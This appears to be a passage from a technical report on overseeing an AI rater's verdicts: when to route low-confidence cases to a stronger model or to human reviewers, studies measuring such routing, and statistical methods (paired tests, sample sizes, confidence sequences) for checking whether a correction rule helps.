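| Low confidence (4,000) | 840 | 280 | +560 |
| High confidence (16,000) | 560 | 1,520 | −960 |
| All (20,000) | 1,400 | 1,800 | −400 |

The opportunity is 7% and the risk is 9%, so reviewing everything would lower accuracy from 90% to 88%. Sending 4,000 verdicts at random would make 80 more of them wrong. Although the reviewer is less accurate than the rater overall, reviewing only the low-confidence group would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

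A perfect router would pick whichever source was right and reach 97% accuracy. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 7 points. If the risk is zero, the reviewer is at least as good on every case, so routing can save money but can't be more accurate than sending the reviewer every case.

The same quantities give a rule for any group of cases. Let p be the AI's error rate in the group, c the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy if pc is greater than (1 − p)d, or

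p > d/(c + d).

For this reviewer the limit is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The error rate is 30% in the low-confidence group and 5% in the high-confidence group, so only the low-confidence group should go to review. Including costs raises the limit to 25% at the earlier prices of $20 for an error and $2 for a review.

To estimate c and d, the overseer needs the AI's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer on the audited cases. An ordinary audit doesn't supply all three. If the human auditor is also the second reviewer, and the auditor's answer counts as correct, the measured risk is zero by definition. A more careful panel therefore has to decide the correct answer for at least some of the cases.

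A small audit will give a poor estimate of c because the estimate depends only on the cases the AI got wrong. If a random audit of 100 verdicts contains ten errors and the reviewer corrects seven, c could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If d is 10%, the limit on p is then between 10% and 20%. That is precise enough for the rater, because one of its groups has an error rate well below that range and the other has one well above it. But it wouldn't be precise enough to decide what to do with a group that is wrong 15% of the time.

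### A cheap judge with a stronger one behind it

Li and colleagues tested the simplest kind of routing, in which the commercial judge JEV passes its uncertain cases to a stronger model, GPT-6. To choose between two answers, JEV judges the pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If its confidence is below a threshold, GPT-6 decides without seeing JEV's verdict. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. The baseline is to have GPT-6 judge every case, so routing succeeds if it costs less than that without losing much accuracy.

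JEV's confidence was a good guide to which cases to send to GPT-6. Across 4,850 judgments from three benchmarks, JEV was right 94.7% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the same cases. On the other 1,106 cases, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Sending only the cases below 90% to GPT-6 gave an overall accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for using GPT-6 on every case, at a third of the cost. Spending the same money on randomly chosen cases would have given 89.0%.

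The overseer has to choose the threshold from labelled cases that both judges have marked. For each case, let δ be 1 if routing gives the right verdict and GPT-6 alone gives the wrong one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the two do equally well. Li and colleagues compared two rules, each of which picks the cheapest threshold that passes. The point rule accepts a threshold if the average of δ is at least −0.02, meaning a measured loss of no more than two percentage points. The lower-bound rule allows for sampling error by requiring

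average of δ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of δ and n is the number of labelled cases.

They first used the point rule on 96 pairs of answers, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. With GPT-6 as the second judge, the rule gave a threshold of 90%. On 1,610 new pairs, routing was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. With another strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the second judge, the rule gave a threshold of 70%. Routing was then 0.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone across all the new pairs, but this combined a gain of 0.8 points on RewardBench with a loss of 4.8 on JudgeBench, where too many of JEV's mistakes were accepted instead of being sent to the second judge.

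A sample with 32 JudgeBench pairs could hardly have revealed this, because a loss of 4.8% amounts to one or two of those pairs, and the point rule tolerates a net loss of one pair in 96. A gain on RewardBench can also cancel out a loss on JudgeBench. When Li and colleagues replaced JEV with other inexpensive judges, with GPT-6 as the second reviewer, three of them held up on RewardBench but lost between 4.4 and 7.4 points on JudgeBench.

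They then simulated choosing the threshold 2,000 times for each sample size. Each time, they drew the labelled pairs from a pool of 1,850 and scored the chosen threshold on the rest. The table shows how often routing scored more than two points below GPT-6 alone.

| Labelled pairs | Point rule, one threshold | Lower-bound rule, one threshold | Point rule, a threshold per benchmark | Lower-bound rule, a threshold per benchmark |
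|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39.7% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| 96 | 44.0% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 192 | 48.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| 384 | 50.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

With about 100 labels, the lower-bound rule cuts the risk from roughly 45% to 5%, but it requires more calls to GPT-6. With 96 labels, the typical single threshold sent 32% of pairs to GPT-6 under the lower-bound rule and 6% under the point rule.

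Oddly, more labels make the point rule slightly worse, partly because of a coincidence. Over the whole pool, JEV alone was 1.97 points less accurate than GPT-6, just under the permitted loss of two points. Never calling GPT-6 is the cheapest option, and it passes whenever JEV does slightly better on the sample than it does overall. The remaining pairs are then slightly harder for JEV than average, so the loss on them tends to exceed two points. The point rule would probably have looked much safer with a tolerance of three points. Still, a rule that always takes the cheapest option within the tolerance will often choose one whose loss is close to the limit.

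Under the lower-bound rule, even a small loss means a threshold needs many labels to pass. If routing loses one pair and gains none, the lower bound is −2.645/n, so the threshold needs at least 133 labels. With two losses and no gains, it needs about 217.

The rule isn't strict enough when there are no losses. If routing and GPT-6 do equally well on every labelled pair, s and the lower bound are both zero, even for a sample of ten. The prediction-powered estimates had the same fault when an audit found no disagreements. By the zero-error formula, 100 pairs without a loss are compatible with a true loss of up to 3%, and ruling out a loss of 2% takes 149 such pairs. With fewer labels than that, the rule is a sensible precaution rather than a 95% guarantee.

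### The safe rule in a live test

Li and colleagues then ran the procedure live on two new sets of questions where JEV was weak. One had 500 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. The other had 270 JudgeBench pairs written by a different model than before. They fixed the rules before making any calls, used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose its threshold, and tested on the remaining 570.

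The lower-bound rule chose thresholds of 95% and 99%. Neither threshold had produced a loss among its 100 labelled pairs, so both passed with a lower bound of zero. At the 99% threshold, JEV had accepted only eight of the 100 pairs, which is very little evidence about the verdicts it would accept later. On the test pairs, routing and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%, while JEV alone scored 76.1%. But JEV passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so the cost fell by only a quarter and the typical waiting time hardly changed.

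The point rule would have chosen 90% for both sets. It would have sent 60% of the pairs to GPT-6 and lost 0.5 points overall and 1.2 on JudgeBench, both within the tolerance. The lower-bound rule therefore gained half a point of accuracy here, at an extra cost of about 14% of GPT-6's fee. Its greater benefit is that it protects against the occasional bad threshold, but one test on two sets of questions can't show how often bad thresholds occur.

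The labels can also cost more than the routing saves. In the live test, routing saved about $4 per 1,000 pairs. An overseer who paid a dollar for each of the 200 labels would recover the $200 only after judging about 49,000 pairs, or almost two and a half months of the rater's work.

No confidence threshold helps if the first judge is confident when it is wrong. JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. When JEV checked general responses for false statements without any reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence distinguished errors from correct verdicts no better than chance.

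### Sending uncertain cases to people

GPT-6 was much more accurate than JEV on the hard questions, so an overseer could always rely on it for those. But human reviewers are often less accurate than the AI they review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied such a case at Google DeepMind. Their AI used web searches to check the facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

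The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five or six people on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That is a net gain of about 30 right answers. The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so sending those to people as well would have lowered accuracy. At the speed these people worked, each extra right answer took about two hours of rating.

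The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. They picked 62% from the thresholds that gave the best result, and their significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't account for that choice. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since routing also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds below 74%. Routing at 62% beat the AI again in later rounds with new human ratings, though by then the people had more practice. Those rounds reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so they couldn't show whether the threshold would work on new ones. Choosing the threshold on half of the sentences and measuring the gain on the other half would have been a fairer test.

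Jain and colleagues also gave people help from the AI on cases where it was uncertain. Showing them the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a further round, enough people received this kind of help to take a majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When people saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

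### A large opportunity that routers missed

Shi and colleagues looked for the same kind of gain on a wider range of tasks. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions about cultural facts, unsafe instructions to household robots and deceptive messages from AI systems. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. People were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

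The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. Items that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, and people were right on only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. If the two sources' errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of those items, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%.

Even so, people were more useful partners for the AI than another model was. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.60, compared with about 0.41 for a model's errors and people's. On the test items, someone who always chose correctly between the two models would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with at least 78.1% when choosing between people and either model. An overseer who picks a second reviewer by overall accuracy alone could easily pick the less helpful one.

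Shi and colleagues then tried to realise the opportunity with ordinary routing rules. One rule took whichever answer came with higher confidence. Another used the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used logistic regressions to predict whether the human and the AI would each be right. They tested these rules in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a recalibration method and a pairing of people with a model.

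For each configuration, they counted only the rule that did best on the test items. This favours routing, because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which rule would do best. These rules still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

That comparison is demanding because the better source differed between datasets, and an overseer with a new kind of task wouldn't know which source was better. Over all 3,163 test items, combining Sonnet with unassisted people reached at most 68.0%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for people alone. So routing helped an overseer who would otherwise have used Sonnet for everything, but it gained only one of the twelve percentage points available.

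Some rules sent few or no items to people. With Gemini, the logistic regressions assigned every item to the AI and missed all 418 possible human corrections. The threshold rule sent people only 54 of the 3,163 items and gained 15 corrections.

People also gave many useful answers on items where the AI was confident. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people judged correctly. A rule that selects items only when repeated answers disagree would leave out these 39.

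Low confidence also did not reliably show that people would do better. Sonnet answered each question five times, and the following counts cover questions where no more than three answers agreed and either people or Sonnet were right, but not both. People were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 on questions about culture, while people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 on a set of reasoning puzzles. The overseer therefore has to predict the reviewer's errors as well as the AI's.

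Showing people the AI's suggestions made their answers less useful for routing. In one version, people saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which reduces the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%. When Sonnet's preferred answer about a deceptive message was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. Different people took part in each version and the assignment may not have been random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an overseer should collect the reviewer's answer before showing them the AI's.

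### Why the results differ

The limit d/(c + d) explains much of the difference between these experiments. The table gives the limit for each pairing, calculated from the published counts and shares. The table leaves out Jain and colleagues' study because their figures don't separate c from d.

| Reviewer and AI | AI's errors corrected (c) | AI's right answers spoiled (d) | Error rate above which review helps | AI's overall error rate |
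|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 reviewing JEV on JudgeBench | 80% | 3% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-6 reviewing JEV on RewardBench | 51% | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| People reviewing Sonnet on safety-related items | 37% | 24% | 39% | 35% |

On JudgeBench, review would improve almost any group of JEV's verdicts with a noticeable error rate. A badly chosen threshold therefore loses accuracy only if it sends too few cases, and sending every case is safe. On RewardBench, sending every pair to GPT-6 would slightly reduce accuracy, from 92.9% to 92.5%. But JEV's errors are concentrated among its least confident verdicts, so sending only about a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy to 93.8%.

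People reviewing Sonnet's answers can help only in groups of items where Sonnet is wrong at least about 39% of the time. A confidence measure has to find those groups, and a small mistake in either direction cancels the gain. The 39% threshold is an average. People probably correct fewer errors and spoil more right answers on the hardest items, which would raise the threshold there.

The quality of the confidence scores mattered too. Jain and colleagues' AI was fairly well calibrated, and 50 runs per sentence gave a fine scale for choosing a threshold. Shi and colleagues measured agreement across five answers per item, so many wrong answers tied with right ones at full agreement. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.88 for JEV on RewardBench.

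The kind of task may explain some of the rest. Jain and colleagues say they succeeded because their AI's confidence was informative and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy may fall less in fact-checking because they can search for evidence the AI missed. The closest dataset in Shi and colleagues' collection has 240 test questions that call for a web search. Routing these questions between Sonnet and people reached 86.2%, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone and 80.4% for people alone. But Gemini alone reached 89.2%, so switching to a better model would have helped more than adding people.

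Shi and colleagues also used a stricter test. They fitted each rule to training items pooled from several datasets, then tested it on new items, including some from two datasets that had supplied no training items. A threshold fitted to a mixture can be wrong for each part of it, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol and JudgeBench. Jain and colleagues needed a threshold for only one task and didn't test it on new sentences. The gap between the two studies would probably be smaller if both had used the same test, though confirming a gain of one or two points takes far more audited cases than choosing a threshold.

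### Learning to defer from a few examples

Confidence-based routing uses information about the AI to guess when a reviewer would do better. Learning to defer trains a model on the reviewer's record as well. In a common version, based on work by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, the model divides its probability between the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". For each training case, the loss is

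−log(probability of the true answer) − log(probability of "defer"),

with the second term included only if the reviewer was right on that case. The model therefore learns to give "defer" a high probability on the kinds of case that the reviewer usually gets right. With enough data, it defers when the reviewer's chance of being right is greater than that of its own best answer.

Training the model may require many cases, each with both the true answer and the reviewer's answer. Shi and colleagues trained a related router on 794 questions to predict when people would do better than a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. It got 13 more questions right than always using the human answer, while a perfect router would have got about 330 more right.

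Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to reduce the number of answers needed from reviewers. Their method learns from a few images, each with an expert's label and the true label, to predict whether that expert will be right on another image. It uses these predictions to simulate the expert's labels for the rest of the training set, then trains a deferral model on the simulated labels.

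The smallest samples had 20 labels per expert, two for each of ten kinds of object, but the accuracies Ramgolam and colleagues quote are for larger samples. With 100 labels per expert on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the combined system was right about 89% of the time. The image classifier alone was right 76.3% of the time and the experts 82.0%. The researchers report that 50 labels were enough to close most of the gap to a system trained on every expert's real labels. At test time, though, the system also used 50 labelled examples from each expert to decide when to defer to that expert.

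These results are little help in estimating how many labels a real reviewer would need, because the experts were simulated. Each one was always right on eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong on the other two, so a single example of each kind would be enough to learn everything about that expert. If a human reviewer were right 90% of the time on some topics and 70% on others, two right answers in a row would occur 81% of the time on a strong topic and 49% on a weak one, which would hardly distinguish the two. By the normal approximation, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 39 cases per topic, or 390 for ten topics.

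Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts who are consistently right or consistently wrong on similar cases, and that a few inconsistent labels can do disproportionate harm. They used a weak classifier because a strong one would have left the experts little to add. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten kinds of object, deferring to them made every version of the system 0.9 to 12.3 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

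An overseer with several possible reviewers can also avoid asking all of them about every training case. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data. For each case, it picks one reviewer at random and is more likely to query that reviewer when the remaining rules disagree about them. It then weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in an audit sample with unequal selection chances, and drops the rules that do clearly worse than the best one. DeSalvo and colleagues report the same accuracy as the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the reviewer queries.

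Both methods reduce the number of answers needed from reviewers, but they assume that the true answers for the whole training set are already known. That suits a company with a large labelled dataset and expensive specialists. For an overseer with 100 audited cases, true answers are usually harder to get than reviewers' answers. A stronger model's answer may cost about a cent, but a person has to spend time finding out whether it is right.

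## Testing the error model against doing nothing

A correction or routing rule that looks good on the cases used to build it may still do worse than no rule on new ones. The overseer can check this by comparing performance with and without the rule on audited cases, but has to decide how to judge the comparison before seeing the results.

### Setting up the comparison

The overseer first writes down what doing nothing means here, how to measure success and how large a loss would be tolerable. The choice of measure matters a great deal. A rule that sends the rater's low-confidence verdicts to the second reviewer raises accuracy in that group by 14 points. At $2 a review and $20 an error, the rule has to raise accuracy by at least 10 points to pay for itself, so it is much easier to show that it improves accuracy than that it saves money.

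Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh also examined 16 claims that a compressed model, a version that takes fewer resources to run, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

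The overseer then needs audited cases that were not used to fit or choose the rule, because choosing a rule by its results on the test cases makes it look better than it is. Suppose an overseer tries ten unrelated rules on the same 200 cases, and each rule makes a wrong verdict right or a right verdict wrong in 5.6% of them. Even if none of the rules truly improves accuracy, the best of the ten will appear to improve it by about 2.6 points on average. The gain that Jain and colleagues measured may be inflated in the same way.

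Setting cases aside for testing leaves fewer to fit the rule, which is a serious loss when there are only 200. In five-fold cross-validation, the overseer divides the cases into five groups of 40, fits the rule on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has served as the test group. Every case is then used for testing, but never on a rule it helped to fit. The overseer has to make every choice again in each round, including the threshold. The five rules share most of their data, so the usual interval for the result is often somewhat too narrow.

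Finally, the overseer applies both courses to the same test cases and reports the difference with an interval. Suppose a test of the routing rule uses 500 randomly drawn verdicts. On average, the second reviewer will correct 21 of the rater's mistakes and spoil 7 right verdicts, a net gain of 14 cases, or 2.8 points. With b corrected and c spoiled out of n cases, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

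which is 1.05 points here. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.9 points.

### Why only disagreements count

In the other 472 cases, the final verdict is equally good under both courses, so these cases cancel out of the difference. The test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the remaining 28. If the rule made no difference on average, each of these would be equally likely to be a correction or a spoiled verdict. McNemar's statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), or 196/28 = 7.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

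An overseer who tested each course on a separate set of 500 cases would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the interval would include zero. The same thing happens when people compare two published accuracy figures as if they came from separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

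Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect damage from compression. By this test, a drop of 0.79 points in Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy was highly significant. They also showed that removing the questions both models get right or both get wrong doesn't change the strength of the evidence.

To compare the rater's accuracy with the reviewer's, an overseer needs to audit only the answers on which they disagree. If both pass an answer, or both fail it, they are either both right or both wrong, so that answer doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the test above, auditors would have to check only the 28 verdicts that the reviewer overturned. The auditors shouldn't know which verdict came from the rater, in case they tend to favor it. This method measures only the difference, so the overseer still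 needs an ordinary random audit to learn how accurate either one is.

With few disagreements, a test can detect only a very lopsided result. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, and if there are only six, all must be in the same direction. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates that it takes about 30 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-to-one split like the one in the rater's example.

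The version of the test matters at these sizes. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, reanalysed a study of 21 children in which an airway problem appeared in seven after a transplant and disappeared in one. The p-value was 0.070 with the exact test and 0.034 with the simple formula. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its p-value was 0.039. Across the 9,595 settings they examined, the simple formula's false alarm rate slightly exceeded the intended 5% in 29% of them. The mid-p test's rate stayed within 5% in every setting, and the test needed fewer cases than the exact test.

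### How many cases a routing test needs

Overseers can use Jain and colleagues' fact-checking results to plan a test of their own. On the 14.6% of sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The calculation below, which is original to this report, gives the number of cases an overseer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 10.8-point gain like this one at the 5% significance level.

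Kotawala gives the standard formula. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two sources' errors,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose first that the errors are independent within the group, so that people do equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. Then ρ is zero and n = 7.85 × 0.444/0.0117, or about 300 cases from the group. Only 14.6% of all cases belong to the group, so an overseer drawing at random from all cases would need about 2,000.

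| Correlation between errors | Cases from the group | Cases drawn at random | Disagreements to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 360 | 2,500 | 195 |
| 0 | 300 | 2,000 | 136 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 1,600 | 88 |
| 0.4 | 180 | 1,200 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 800 | 23 |
| 0.79 (the maximum) | 65 | 450 | 7 |

For a given gain, correlated errors make the test easier because they leave fewer disagreements to add noise. At the maximum, people are right whenever the AI is, so every disagreement is a correction. (Correlated errors also tend to make the gain itself smaller, which works against the overseer.)

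Without an estimate of the correlation, an overseer can reasonably plan for independent errors. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* assumes independence to set the upper end of its range for the disagreement rate, and uses the difference in accuracy as the lower end. Jain and colleagues' figures give a range of 10.8% to 45.5%. A negative correlation is possible but unlikely, given the correlation of 0.41 in Shi and colleagues' data. The correlation may be lower among low-confidence cases, because the AI's confidence has already separated out some of the hard ones.

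The size of the gain is a bigger worry. If the true gain were half as large, the overseer would need about 1,250 cases from the group.

Kotawala found that three of five popular sample-size formulas and calculators can give too few cases when the user multiplies their answer for separate samples by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation, to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, they give 515 cases, but the correct number is 1,028.

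All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but sentences from the same AI response, or questions on the same subject, often succeed or fail together. If each cluster has m cases and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five sentences per response and r = 0.1, the 300 cases become 420. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's requirement rose much more, from 432 questions to 13,621, after allowing for the benchmark's 14 subjects, because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects.

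### Showing a gain and ruling out a loss

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the two options are equally good. Suppose the overseer tests the routing rule on only 150 random verdicts, and the reviewer corrects six wrong verdicts and spoils two correct ones. The estimated gain is 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 6.3. This result doesn't show a gain, but it does rule out a loss of more than two points, which may be all the overseer wanted to know.

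To rule out a loss larger than m with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and an 80% chance of success, the overseer needs

n = 6.18 × (variance of the difference) / (true gain + m)².

For the rater, it takes about 150 random cases to rule out a two-point loss and about 550 to show a gain. Ruling out the loss takes so few cases because the rule does help. If the reviewer corrected and spoiled equal numbers of verdicts, still 5.6% in total, ruling out a two-point loss would take about 870 cases. If the rule caused a one-point loss, ruling out a two-point loss would take about 3,500.

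Singh's calculations for compressed models show how many cases this can take when there is no gain to make it easier. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the questions and only the second on 8.5%. Singh calculates that, with this much disagreement, it would take 2,730 questions to show that the two are within two points of each other. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple the number.

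Even 2,730 questions are too few for the claim Singh wants to support. Showing that two models differ by less than two points in either direction requires passing two one-sided tests. If the models really are equal, that many questions give an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 60% chance of passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% would take nearly 3,800 questions. The formula is right for an overseer who only wants to rule out a loss, because that requires only one test.

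### Checking after every batch

Audited cases usually arrive in batches. If an overseer runs the test after each batch and adopts the rule at the first significant gain, every test is another opportunity for a misleading result, as when an overseer extends a failed audit. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the false alarm rates for equally spaced tests at the 5% level when there is no real difference: 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. About half of these false alarms are apparent gains and half are apparent losses.

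Stopping at the first good result also exaggerates real gains. The rater's routing rule has a true gain of 2.8 points, but after 100 random verdicts it can pass a mid-p test only if it appears to gain at least five. An overseer who stops there will overestimate the gain by at least 2.2 points.

A confidence sequence removes the problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals that remains valid however long sampling continues. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, whereas there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain it. The guarantee therefore still holds if the evaluator looks at the results after each question and decides when to stop, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation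 of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

A classic version, due to Herbert Robbins, puts the ends of the interval at a distance of

(s/n) × √((n + v) × ln((n + v)/(0.0025v)))

either side of the average difference, where s is the standard deviation of the difference for a single case. The overseer fixes v in advance, and the interval does best, compared with an ordinary one, when n is about eight times v. With 500 cases and v = 60, the rater's interval is 2.8 points give or take 3.2, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary interval. The overseer would have to continue auditing. (The formula is exact for normal data with a known variance and approximate here.)

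*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary tests with tests built for continuous checking. It used simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the tests built for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that researchers also get too many false positives when they compare two robot control programs by repeating a test designed for a single use.

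The protection required 2.15 times as many cases in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro. But an overseer can stop early when the answer is obvious. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used the method to determine which of 395 language models belonged in the top three on the MMLU benchmark, and needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation because most of the models scored far below the top.

Testing at a few planned points requires fewer audited cases than allowing a test at any time. Five equally spaced tests keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% if each uses a significance threshold of about 1.6%. Planned tests are probably the most practical choice for an overseer who audits monthly.

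*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives another answer, based on the Bayesian principle that a conclusion depends only on the data and the prior (what the analyst believed beforehand), not on why the analyst stopped collecting data. The principle is correct, but it doesn't limit how often a useless rule will pass. If the prior is too optimistic about new rules, repeated checking will still lead the overseer to adopt too many of them.

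### Checking predicted probabilities

Some error models only predict the probability that each verdict is wrong, without changing any verdicts. To check such a model, the overseer has to compare its predicted probabilities with actual error rates, which can take far more cases than comparing two courses of action.

As a rule of thumb, medical researchers used to test a prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who didn't, or 200 of each. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, showed that these numbers often leave the results too imprecise, particularly for the calibration slope. The slope is also harder to estimate when a model gives nearly everyone a similar risk. In the simulation where predictions varied least, the 95% interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 outcomes, so it couldn't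 distinguish a good model from a very bad one.

They replaced the rule with a simulation:

1. Specify how the model's predictions are likely to be distributed among the new cases, and how well calibrated they are likely to be.
2. Choose how narrow the interval for each measure of performance should be.
3. Pick a sample size, simulate predictions and outcomes for that many cases, and calculate the intervals.
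4. Repeat this about 500 times and average the widths.
5. Change the sample size and start again, until it is just large enough for every measure.

Snell and colleagues applied this to a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, in a population where about 22% of patients had one. Estimating how well the model ranked patients required only 385 cases for an interval 0.1 wide. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval about 0.2 wide required 2,430 cases, including 531 with a clot. With 461 cases, enough for about 100 clots, the interval for the slope was 0.46 wide. In a different population where 13% had a clot, the requirement rose to 3,156 cases.

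By the same standard, an overseer would need about 3,600 audited verdicts for the rater's two confidence groups. With 200, the interval for the slope would be about 0.85 wide. Most overseers therefore can't show that an error model's probabilities are accurate, but they may not need to. Snell and colleagues accept that the choice of precision is subjective and that fewer cases may be enough if calibration matters less than the model's practical benefit. An overseer can instead ask whether more audits are likely to lead to a better decision.

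### What another audit is worth

The expected value of sample information is the average improvement in results that an overseer can expect from collecting a given number of extra cases before deciding. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, define it for medical prediction models as

average over possible new data of (expected benefit of the course that then looks best) − (expected benefit of the course that looks best now).

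The expected value of new data can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the data. It is zero if no possible result would change the decision. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, which is what the decision-maker would gain by learning the truth.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate the value of a new sample by simulating the future study many times. In each simulation, they give the existing cases random weights to create one possible version of the truth, draw a new sample from it, and add that sample to the existing cases. They then pick the course of action that looks best in the combined data and record its benefit in that version of the truth. The value of the sample is the average of these benefits minus the average benefit of the course that looks best now. For right-or-wrong outcomes, a faster method needs only the counts of each kind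 of result.

One study estimated the value of collecting more data for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 500 American patients as the existing data. Doctors could aggressively treat everyone, no one, or only patients whose predicted risk was above a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 2%, a further study of 1,000 patients would provide about 80% of the value of perfect information. Applied to the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that is equivalent to correctly identifying 806 more patients who would otherwise die. Beyond about 4,000 patients, extra data added little. With cutoffs of 5% or 10%, even perfect information was worth nothing, because the model was almost certainly the best choice already.

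Suppose the overseer has audited 20 of the rater's tax verdicts and found two wrong. At that error rate and the earlier prices, accepting all 1,000 of a month's tax verdicts would cost $2,000. Reviewing them all would cost the same if reviews catch every error, so the overseer has no reason to prefer either.

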